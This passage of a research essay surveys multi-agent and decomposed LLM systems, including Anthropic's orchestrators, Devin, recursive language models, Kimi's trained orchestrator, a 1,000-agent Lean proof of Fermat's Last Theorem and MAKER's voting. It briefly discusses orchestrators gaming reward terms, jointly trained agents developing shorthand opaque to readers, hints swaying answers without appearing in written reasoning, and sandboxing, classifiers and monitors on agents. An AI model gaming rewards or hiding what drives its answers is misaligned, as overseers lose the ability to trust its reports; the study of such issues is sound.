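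Much of the gain may come from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Its single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic thinks such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". If so, subagents are a way around the limits of a single context, and dividing the work need not improve the reasoning in any other way. The 90.2% figure doesn't measure how a single agent would do with the same number of tokens.

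Anthropic mostly evaluated end results. A language model graded each finished report for accuracy, citations, completeness, quality of sources and sensible use of tools. Anthropic thought developers usually couldn't check whether agents had followed the correct steps, because two runs on the same question can take different but equally valid routes. This is a good argument against prescribing a route in advance, but a weaker one against judging the steps, since a reader can often tell whether a search was sensible without having prescribed it.

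The developers looked for faults by watching agents work step by step in simulations. Human testers noticed that early agents chose low-quality pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers. In the live product, Anthropic monitors patterns in the agents' decisions but not the contents of conversations, to protect users' privacy. Ought's writings on supervision gave little attention to privacy as an obstacle.

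### Subagents that disagree

The day before Anthropic's post, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers against such designs. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, gave the example of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The orchestrator has one subagent build the moving background and another build the bird. The first produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second produces a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

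Showing both subagents the original request would help, but they could still choose different visual styles. Yan attributed this to the implicit decisions that actions carry. An agent that draws a bird also decides the drawing's colours and level of detail, and another agent that can't see those decisions may make conflicting ones. He recommended a single agent that works through the whole job in order, with another model to condense the history when it gets too long.

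A small calculation shows how quickly such conflicts can build up. Suppose that a job leaves 20 decisions unstated, and that two subagents would independently agree on each with probability 0.95. The chance that they agree on all of them is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

so about two jobs in three would contain at least one mismatch.

This is a problem for factored cognition, which assumes that subtasks can stand alone. In Ought's Primer, a subquestion had to make sense to someone who hadn't seen the original question. "Build a bird that you can move up and down" meets that requirement, but the result has to fit something the helper can't see.

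This problem mostly doesn't arise with questions of fact. If two subagents correctly list the boards of two companies, their answers can't contradict each other, because both describe the same world. But subagents that each design half of a game can both do good work and still produce halves that don't match. Anthropic and Yan therefore disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Anthropic thought most coding tasks were a poor fit for teams of agents, and Yan approved of how Claude Code used subagents at the time, mostly to answer well-defined questions.

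Dividing research among subagents can also go wrong. When Anthropic's lead agent gave its subagents the short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) suggests that tasks which need the same understanding should usually go to the same agent. He was using four subagents to restructure a program, and two of them were changing different files in the same area. Each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before it could start. His evidence is a single session, but the rule seems sensible, and it differs from Ought's aim of making tasks small.

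Garg was also surprised when the orchestrator suggested checking on its subagents and the tool it used copied a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the orchestrator's context. The transcript stayed there for the rest of the session. He now tells orchestrators not to do this. The rule saves context, but the orchestrator then judges its subagents only by their reports, and nobody checks their steps unless a person reads the transcripts.

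### One agent writes, others advise

By April 2026, Cognition was running several agents together. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still opposed having many agents write in parallel, but he had found designs that worked when one agent did all the writing and others gave advice.

Code review is the simplest case. When Devin finishes a change, a separate agent reviews it without seeing the user's instructions or Devin's earlier work. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. Devin has the user's instructions, so it decides which reported bugs to act on, and the two agents exchange feedback before a person looks at the code.

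Yan reports that review works best when the reviewer starts with no shared context. A reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions has to work out what the code does by reading it, and may flag something the user was wrong to ask for. It also has less to read. After hours of work, Devin's context is full of old commands and abandoned ideas, and models tend to miss details in long contexts.

Withholding context thus seems more useful for checking work than for dividing it, at least in software. But Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares Devin's context, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The reviewer is also very different from an Ought-style helper with a tiny task, because it can read as much of the surrounding code as it needs.

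In another design, a cheap model does the work and asks a more expensive one for advice. Cognition's own small model, SWE-1.5, wasn't good enough at this, because it was poor at identifying when it needed help and what to ask. Sending the expensive model the whole context and a broad question like "what should I do?" worked better than having the small model select what was relevant. The design helped on the hardest problems when both models were strong.

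Devin can also manage copies of itself on larger jobs. Yan found that the managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and wrote as if their helpers had context they lacked. Helpers also failed to pass on discoveries that other helpers needed. Yan thinks training could fix these problems, but calls loose networks of agents that negotiate with one another "mostly a distraction".

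Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use several agents where one would work better.

### Delegation inside a program

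Measuring what delegation adds requires keeping the model, tools and budget the same and changing only whether the agent can call helpers. Companies' headline figures rarely come from such a comparison. Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports a test in which Anthropic hid 70 bugs in a codebase. A single agent found at most 27, while a team consistently found 66. But the summary gives no token counts, and the single agent would probably also have done better if it had read the code repeatedly.

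*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) comes closer to a controlled test. The model writes the decomposition as a program while it works on the task, whereas in DSPy, a project Khattab led, a developer writes it.

The method stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's context. The model sees only the question, the length of the text and perhaps its opening. It writes some code, sees a shortened version of the output, and writes more code. The code can cut the text into pieces and call a language model on each of them:

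```python
labels = []
for line in text.splitlines():
    labels.append(ask_model("What kind of question is this? " + line))
```

An ordinary orchestrator must write out each instruction, so it can manage perhaps dozens of subagents. A loop like this can make thousands of calls, and their results stay in variables instead of filling the orchestrator's context. Zhang and colleagues call the system a recursive language model because each helper can have the same abilities as the model that calls it, down to a chosen depth. At depth 0 the model can write code but has no helpers. At depth 1 the helpers are plain model calls, and at greater depths they can write code and call helpers of their own.

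They tested this on four tasks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large programs. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model has to piece together an answer from a few documents out of 1,000. In OOLONG, it has to classify nearly every line of a text, and in OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

| Model and method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
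|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text in its context | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, code only (depth 0) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code only (depth 0) | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

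Comparing depth 0 with depth 1 shows the effect of adding helpers. With GPT-5, helpers added only 3 or 4 points on the first two tasks, where most of the improvement came from storing the text outside the context and searching it with code. They added 20 points on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs. A model without helpers tended to classify lines by keywords, which is quick but crude, while a model with helpers could have them read each line properly.

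Higher spending doesn't explain those two gains. The helpers ran on the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and average cost per question rose only from $0.37 to $0.43 on OOLONG and fell from $0.69 to $0.33 on OOLONG-Pairs. But the tests are small (50 questions in OOLONG and 20 in OOLONG-Pairs), so some differences in the table could be due to chance.

Qwen3-Coder benefited much less from delegation. It often made syntax errors, and at greater depths of delegation its helpers made them too. Zhang and colleagues also had to add a warning to its prompt against using too many helpers, because it otherwise made thousands of calls on basic tasks.

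Christiano's forecast about hidden context therefore gets mixed support. Delegation helped GPT-5 about as much as written reasoning helps on some problems, but only on tasks that required reading many separate items. It made little difference on the other tasks.

Another test shows how much the choice of decomposition matters. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% by itself and 50.6% as a recursive language model. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints on how to split up the problems, mathematics rose to 32.0%, computer science to 46.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The model could carry out a good decomposition that it hadn't found itself. Ought had expected splitting a task to become just another subtask for the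 model, but here people were still better at it.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to orchestrate. They collected 2,250 runs by Qwen3-Coder, discarded those that scored zero or finished in one turn, and trained the small model to imitate the orchestrator's turns in the remaining 1,072. This raised its scores by a median of 28%. The helpers needed no special training, since their jobs were ordinary requests. The filter is even looser than DSPy's usual one, because it keeps every turn that led to a partly correct answer, including clumsy ones.

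Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to handle very long texts and harder reasoning. They cite the approach in a 2021 paper on summarizing books piece by piece, which Christiano co-wrote, as an earlier method designed for one kind of task. That paper also used decomposition to make it easier for people to give feedback on a model's work, which was not a purpose of the experiments on recursive language models.

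### Training an orchestrator

Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other company in its sample that had publicly disclosed doing so. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the model learned whether to delegate, when, and to how many subagents. The model can run up to 100 subagents at once.

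Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports like any other tool result. Kimi Team chose this partly because it is hard to tell from the final result which subagents did their jobs well, as with the lucky guess about the director of *Roma*. The orchestrator can still be rewarded for such a guess, but because the subagents are frozen, the reward doesn't train them to guess.

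Freezing the subagents has another advantage, which Kimi Team don't mention. Training the orchestrator and subagents together could produce a shorthand that works between them but means little to a reader. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried about jointly tuned parts for much the same reason. A frozen subagent can't be trained to follow a new shorthand, so the orchestrator has to write fairly ordinary instructions, though it could still learn to exploit the subagent's quirks.

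The reward for an attempt $y$ at a task $x$ has three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

The main term in the reward, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. With that term alone, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for starting subagents. The orchestrator could then cheat by starting many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. To discourage this, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that subagents successfully complete, though an orchestrator could presumably game that too by handing out trivial subtasks. Kimi Team gradually reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counts.

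They also limit how long an attempt can take, measured in what they call critical steps. If the orchestrator takes $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ steps at stage $t$ and its $i$-th subagent takes $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$, then

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big).$$

Among the subagents at each stage, only the slowest adds to the number of critical steps. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and starts three subagents that need 3, 5 and 12 steps. The total is 21 steps, and 13 are critical. If it divides the same work into parts of 6, 7 and 7 steps, the total is still 21, but only 8 are critical. Adding subagents reduces the number of critical steps only if it shortens the longest part.

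On tasks that require wide searches, the trained team had an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. (F1 combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed.) The gain in speed is more impressive than the gain in accuracy, some of which may come from the team doing more total work than a single agent, as a limit on critical steps allows.

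In April 2026 Yan was still adjusting Devin's managers by hand. Kimi Team instead trained its orchestrator to divide tasks in ways that raised the final score, which is closer to the outcome end of Ought's spectrum. A person can still read the orchestrator's instructions, but training favours subtasks that improve the final result, whether or not a reader would find them sensible.

### A thousand agents and a proof checker

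In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. A team of agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every inference follows from its axioms or from results already proved.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The project then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the statements still to prove and the smaller statements each depends on. Dozens of agents using the platform finished the formalization in 11 days. A researcher occasionally told them what to prioritize but gave little other mathematical help.

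Two months later, agents repeated the work without the platform or the researcher. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how he and colleagues at Anthropic gave a lead agent and 999 helpers ordinary programming tools and a shared database. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used about a third of the original's 6 billion output tokens, or roughly 2 million per agent, and its proof was a seventh as long as the original.

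This job was easier than the first, and the model was newer. The team received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The top layer of the decomposition therefore came from outside the team, and the agents worked out everything below it.

A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes the run in more detail. In the first ten minutes, the lead agent set up database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It divided the statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes, the agents had proved three of the 60 statements. The lead then set aside 47 that the agents considered too hard for the time available and moved almost all of them to the other ten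 statements, which they proved in about 70 minutes.

As the team returned to the harder statements, helpers began creating subtasks and claiming them without waiting for the lead. The last big obstacle was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof relies on. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. About 750 helpers finished it in 28.4 hours, splitting any piece that was too large until they had a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep.

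This looks a lot like the tree in Ought's thought experiment. It went deeper only where a problem needed it, an improvement the Primer had left as an exercise. But the helpers were much less isolated than Ought's, because they shared notes and could read one another's finished work.

Mathematical proof suits this kind of division unusually well. A lemma has an exact statement, and anyone can use it without knowing its proof, so two agents can write proofs in completely different styles and the results will still fit together. Definitions are the main exception, because agents that define the same concept differently can't easily combine their results. In the November run, Anthropic supplied the definitions for the 60 statements, which removed some of the implicit decisions that Yan had warned about.

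Software teams have had some success with parallel writing too. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents worked on a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. They wrote 100,000 lines that could build the Linux operating system, without active human intervention and at a cost of $20,000. Yan says such projects succeed because they have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. Even a good test like building Linux covers only some of what a compiler does, so the compiler might still mistranslate another program, whereas Lean checks every inference in a proof.

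Readers can therefore trust the proof without reading it or the record of how the agents found it. In its walk-through of the September version, Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of mostly machine-written code, more than anyone is likely to read.

Ought wanted people to check the steps of a system's reasoning because they couldn't rely on its final results. Here a program checks every step of the final result, so the reasoning the agents used to produce it can be messy. This works because mathematics has an exact standard for a valid inference, which forecasting lacks.

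The proof checker also does not monitor the agents' other actions, so an agent could prove a lemma correctly and also attack another computer. Martin and his colleagues therefore gave each agent an isolated machine with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed each action. These checks were for safety, not for verifying the mathematics.

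People still have to check that the agents proved the right statement. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a carelessly written statement can be much easier to prove than the one its author meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard library. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers' agents work on open problems and Lean checks the results. The site's activity page records cases where agents produced valid proofs of statements that someone had formulated wrongly.

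## A million-step task split into single moves

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could rely on Lean to reject any false inference. Most composed programs have no such checker, so each extra step is another chance for a mistake to get through. Suppose each step is right with probability $p$, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. A chain of $s$ steps then succeeds with probability

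$$p^s.$$

With $p = 0.99$, a chain of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of 100 steps 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. This is a serious problem for factored cognition, which splits a hard task into many easy steps.

### GPT-3 on nested arithmetic

The research group EleutherAI encountered compounding error in an early test of factored cognition with GPT-3. The model had to evaluate expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. In one condition it gave only the answer, and in the other it first wrote out each step, as in the ten worked examples in its prompt.

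| Levels of nesting | Right, answer only | Right, steps written out | Share of written steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 33.8% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 79.6% |

Writing out the steps helped a lot at every level of nesting. The extra computing time doesn't explain this, because padding the answer-only prompts with spaces to the same length made the scores slightly worse. But the share of wrong steps rose with nesting, so estimating overall accuracy as $p^s$, with a fixed per-step accuracy $p$, would have been too optimistic. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps had become too complex for the model.

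Another experiment, closer to amplification, used separate calls to split a function into simpler ones and to combine their values. It scored 22.0%, 5.7% and 0.9% at the three depths, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% for direct answers. The published prompt for combining values contains arithmetic errors in its worked examples (one gives 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38), which may have lowered the scores. On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 stayed near the 20% expected from guessing, with or without steps. EleutherAI thought those problems needed conceptual leaps that the written steps left out.

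### One call per move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made the steps as small as they could and added a way to correct mistakes. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves. Leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, but failed almost completely as the number grew. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves.

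MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. Under this strategy, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model returns a move and the resulting position, which go into the next call's prompt without any earlier history.

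### Voting until one answer leads

For each move, MAKER samples answers until one has $k$ more votes than any other. To see how well this works, suppose only two answers come up and each vote is independently right with probability $p$.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. If it contains $j$ wrong votes, it contains $j + k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer finishes $k$ ahead instead, with probability $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. Swapping has multiplied the probability by $((1-p)/p)^k$, whatever the value of $j$. The wrong answer is therefore $((1-p)/p)^k$ times as likely to win the vote as the right one. Since one of them eventually wins,

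$$P(\text{step right}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}, \qquad P(\text{all } s \text{ steps right}) = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

For $p = 0.99$ and a million steps, this gives:

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | about $10^{-4365}$ | 1 |
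| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | about $10^{-44}$ | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising $k$ from 3 to 4 requires a third more calls, but a run that would probably have failed becomes almost certain to succeed. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so $k = 6$ would be enough for a billion steps.

Voting is also the reason for splitting the task so finely. Votes add up only if correct answers match exactly. A call that wrote 1,000 moves at once would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the program would need tens of thousands of samples to get one correct vote. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

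### The run

Before the full run, the researchers measured how often various models got a single move wrong, then calculated the lead each would need for a 95% chance of finishing without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives these projections, among others:

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead required ($k$) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
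| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |

GPT-4.1 nano has the lowest price per token of the proprietary models, but it makes so many mistakes that voting would cost 12 times as much as with GPT-4.1 mini. The reasoning model o3-mini was hardly more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because OpenAI's service was more dependable over millions of calls.

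MAKER also discards suspect responses, meaning those that are longer than 750 tokens or break the required format, and samples replacements. The researchers call this red-flagging. In one long response, the model missed that disk 2 was under disk 1, found three "only legal" moves, and reasoned in circles until it ran out of space. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

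The full run made every move correctly. Most moves needed only three votes, but one needed 18. On that move, the model sometimes read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 2. The published samples contain two versions of this illegal move, which differ only in where disk 13 appears in the new list. MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes and may have helped the right answer win.

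### When the commonest answer is wrong

The voting formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but the 18-vote move suggests that they aren't entirely. Meyerson and colleagues had checked this beforehand by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. That rules out a model that always fails on the same moves, but a sample of 10,000 could easily miss a handful of bad moves in a million. In the full run, before red-flagging, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independence would predict. Red-flagging removed some of these cases.

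One bad move is enough to ruin the run. If the model gets a particular move right only 40% of the time, and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of 3 votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of 10 gives it less than 2%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) proves a similar result for majority votes, where extra samples can't reduce the failure rate below the share of cases that the model usually gets wrong.

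*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) soon reported such cases in a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a row. The puzzle takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, so $n = 13$ needs only 195. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy, made a separate call for each move, and required a lead of 3. The model o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time at $n = 11$, 16% at $n = 12$ and never at $n = 13$. GPT-5.2 never solved it at $n = 15$ but solved it 96% of the time at $n = 16$, which takes more moves. A few "hard steps" decided the outcome, and these mostly differed between models.

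Many of these failures were copying errors. When a move extended a long block of identical checkers, the model wrote one checker too few or too many. MAKER's program for the Towers of Hanoi discards any position in which a disk is missing or appears twice, and a similar count would catch a missing checker. Pushkin and Abbé left red-flagging out of their comparison, so their results probably understate what MAKER could do on this puzzle. But such a check requires a known property that every correct answer must have, and many tasks have no property that simple.

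Their own remedy, when single-move samples disagree, is to have the model write out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it. The program then pools the predictions for the disputed move. This way, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at $n = 13$, using nearly five times as many tokens as simple voting. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move at $n = 15$ right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Ought wanted small, isolated steps so that people could check them, but here isolation made the model less reliable.

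The difference between models suggests mixing them as another remedy. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose this for business workflows in *The Six Sigma Agent*, though their main calculation still assumes independent errors.

### Tasks without a ready-made split

In the million-step run, the researchers did the part that required insight by deciding what counted as a step and putting the strategy in every prompt. A short ordinary program could have carried out that strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can execute a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. Models often suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies it.

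In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to find the split itself. Some calls proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the program repeated this up to a fixed depth before combining the answers. With enough votes, the program solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards what Ought wanted, but multiplication is an easy case because it has well-known methods and each part has one right answer.

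Voting also depends on that last property. Two correct computer programs can look completely different, so voting counts them as different answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples raised the score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, by only 2 points.

Anchan and Sen tested bookkeeping, which is closer to ordinary office work. They had gpt-oss-20B keep a running balance through deposits, withdrawals, fees and reversals, some of which referred to earlier transactions only by number. Either one agent processed the whole ledger, or each agent processed five transactions and wrote a note for the next, with no voting in either setup.

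| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, five transactions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Splitting the work helped, but not enough to overcome compounding error. Fees aside, agents in the split version got about 3% of transactions wrong. If those mistakes were independent, requiring a lead of 3 votes would cut the error rate to about 1 in 25,000. But if a note omits an amount that the next agent needs, every agent voting on that step will lack it. The Towers of Hanoi avoids this because each move depends only on the current position and the previous move. For the ledgers, Anchan and Sen roughly estimate that about five transactions per agent is best, so going down to one would probably do more harm than good.

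In research, a bad split may not be apparent until much later. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system that writes formal proofs. In one problem, most of the lemmas depended on an early choice of curve. A version of the system that could only keep splitting the task chose a wrong curve and never recovered. The full system also started with a curve that didn't work, but its coordinator traced two failing lemmas back to that choice. The system discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of which it had already proved, switched to a simpler curve, and finished the proof 1.4 hours later. Voting on each lemma wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since most of the discarded lemmas were true.

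### Reliability first, safety as a benefit

Meyerson and colleagues mainly wanted reliability. They argue that hospitals, factories and governments depend on long processes in which a 1% error rate per step is unacceptable, and that better error correction could make small models good enough for such work.

They also claim a safety benefit, in terms close to Ought's, though they don't cite Ought. A call that receives only one small step has limited information about the world and limited influence over it, so people can audit and contain it more easily. Independent calls have less opportunity to collude, and small models may lack some of the dangerous behaviours of larger ones. The researchers also suggest that narrow tasks could reduce the risk of creating AI systems that suffer. Cognizant's blog post about the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), lists "transparency and control" among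 the advantages.

The experiments measured accuracy and cost, not these safety claims. The claim about auditing is plausible for this puzzle, since anyone can check a single move. But the run produced more than three million responses, and MAKER relied on votes instead of having people read them. Votes are a poor substitute for reading if the copies of the model share a flaw. An unusual input that triggers harmful behaviour in one copy could trigger it in the others without any collusion, and the harmful answer would then win the vote.

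## Whether written-out steps show how the answer was reached

Someone who reads a single call from MAKER's run knows that the model had only the information for one move. A long chain of thought written in a single call gives no such assurance, because the model has access to the whole question throughout and may settle on an answer early, then write reasoning that leads to it. Ought's safety argument needs faithful steps, meaning steps that reflect what produced the answer, rather than steps that only make sense to a reader.

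### What a separate call guarantees

Suppose a user asks whether a drug works and adds that she thinks it does. Let $H$ be her hint, $T$ the written steps and $A$ the answer. In a chain of thought, the model can still read the hint while it writes the answer, so the hint can change the answer without leaving any mark on the steps. If a separate call writes the answer and receives only $T$, the hint's influence has to pass through the text. In information theory,

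$$I(H;A) \le I(H;T),$$

where $I(X;Y)$ measures how much a person who learns $X$ finds out about $Y$. If the steps contain no information about the hint, the right-hand side is zero and the answer can't depend on the hint either. This holds however capable the model is.

But the inequality covers any information in the text, including information that a reader would miss. An agent in MONA's loan experiment could pass on an applicant's nationality this way, through tone. A hint about a yes-or-no question is a single bit, and any paragraph can hold far more.

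Isolating the calls also doesn't show how each one produces its answer. If the last call receives twelve findings about the drug and answers "yes", the trace shows what the model read but not which findings affected the answer. The model may have relied on what it learned about the drug in training. Smaller steps leave less of the reasoning hidden inside each call, but some still is.

### A direct test of decomposition

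*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of having a model reason before it answers. One example question was whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

- With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons freely in one call.
- With chain-of-thought decomposition, it still makes one call, but it writes subquestions and answers them as it goes: what kind of dog Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is, how big the pouch is.
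- With factored decomposition, a separate call answers each subquestion without seeing the original question. A final call then reads the original question along with all the subquestions and their answers.

In factored decomposition, the final call still gets the original question, so it can answer without using the steps, as it can in Ought's amplification recipe. Factored decomposition is therefore weaker than the fully isolated arrangement above.

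Nobody could observe the model's real reasoning, so the researchers tested for signs of it. They cut the written reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model already gave its final answer. They inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. They also added remarks in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned these remarks in the written reasoning they looked at, so any loss of accuracy came from an influence that the steps didn't show.

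They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets and one model, a relative of Claude 1.3.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

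Factored decomposition was the most faithful method on all three tests, but it was less accurate than chain of thought. With worked examples in its prompt and no reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Factored decomposition improved on that score by only a third as much as chain of thought did.

The trade-off reverses when users mislead the model. If a share $m$ of questions comes with a wrong suggestion, chain of thought and factored decomposition are equally accurate when

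$$86.0 - 21.3m = 81.8 - 9.2m,$$

which gives $m \approx 0.35$. On these figures, a developer who cares only about accuracy should isolate the steps if more than about a third of her users' questions contain a wrong suggestion.

Chain-of-thought decomposition is a useful control because its steps look just like those of factored decomposition. Wrong suggestions hurt it more than they hurt ordinary chain of thought, so listing subquestions gave no protection by itself. The protection in factored decomposition seems to have come from answering each subquestion in isolation. Factored decomposition still lost 9.2 points, probably because the calls that wrote the subquestions and the final answer could both see the suggestion. In another test, the correct answer to every worked example was "A", which had little effect on any of the three methods.

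The test with inserted mistakes is harder to interpret because a model that notices and corrects a mistake will keep its answer, which lowers its measured faithfulness. To some extent, a model that relies on its steps is vulnerable to errors in them, which is also why MAKER needed voting.

Reading the samples turned up other problems. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes asked them again instead of fixing them. Occasionally the answers to the subquestions supported more than one choice, and the model picked the right one in its last call without the trace showing how.

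Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't know how further training would change the trade-off. Models in 2023 could also do far less within a single call than current models can.

### Hard problems with no visible reasoning

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token. If a problem needs more sequential operations than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A chain of thought on a hard problem is therefore likely to contain some of the computation that leads to the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading chains of thought could catch misbehaviour far better than watching only actions and outputs.

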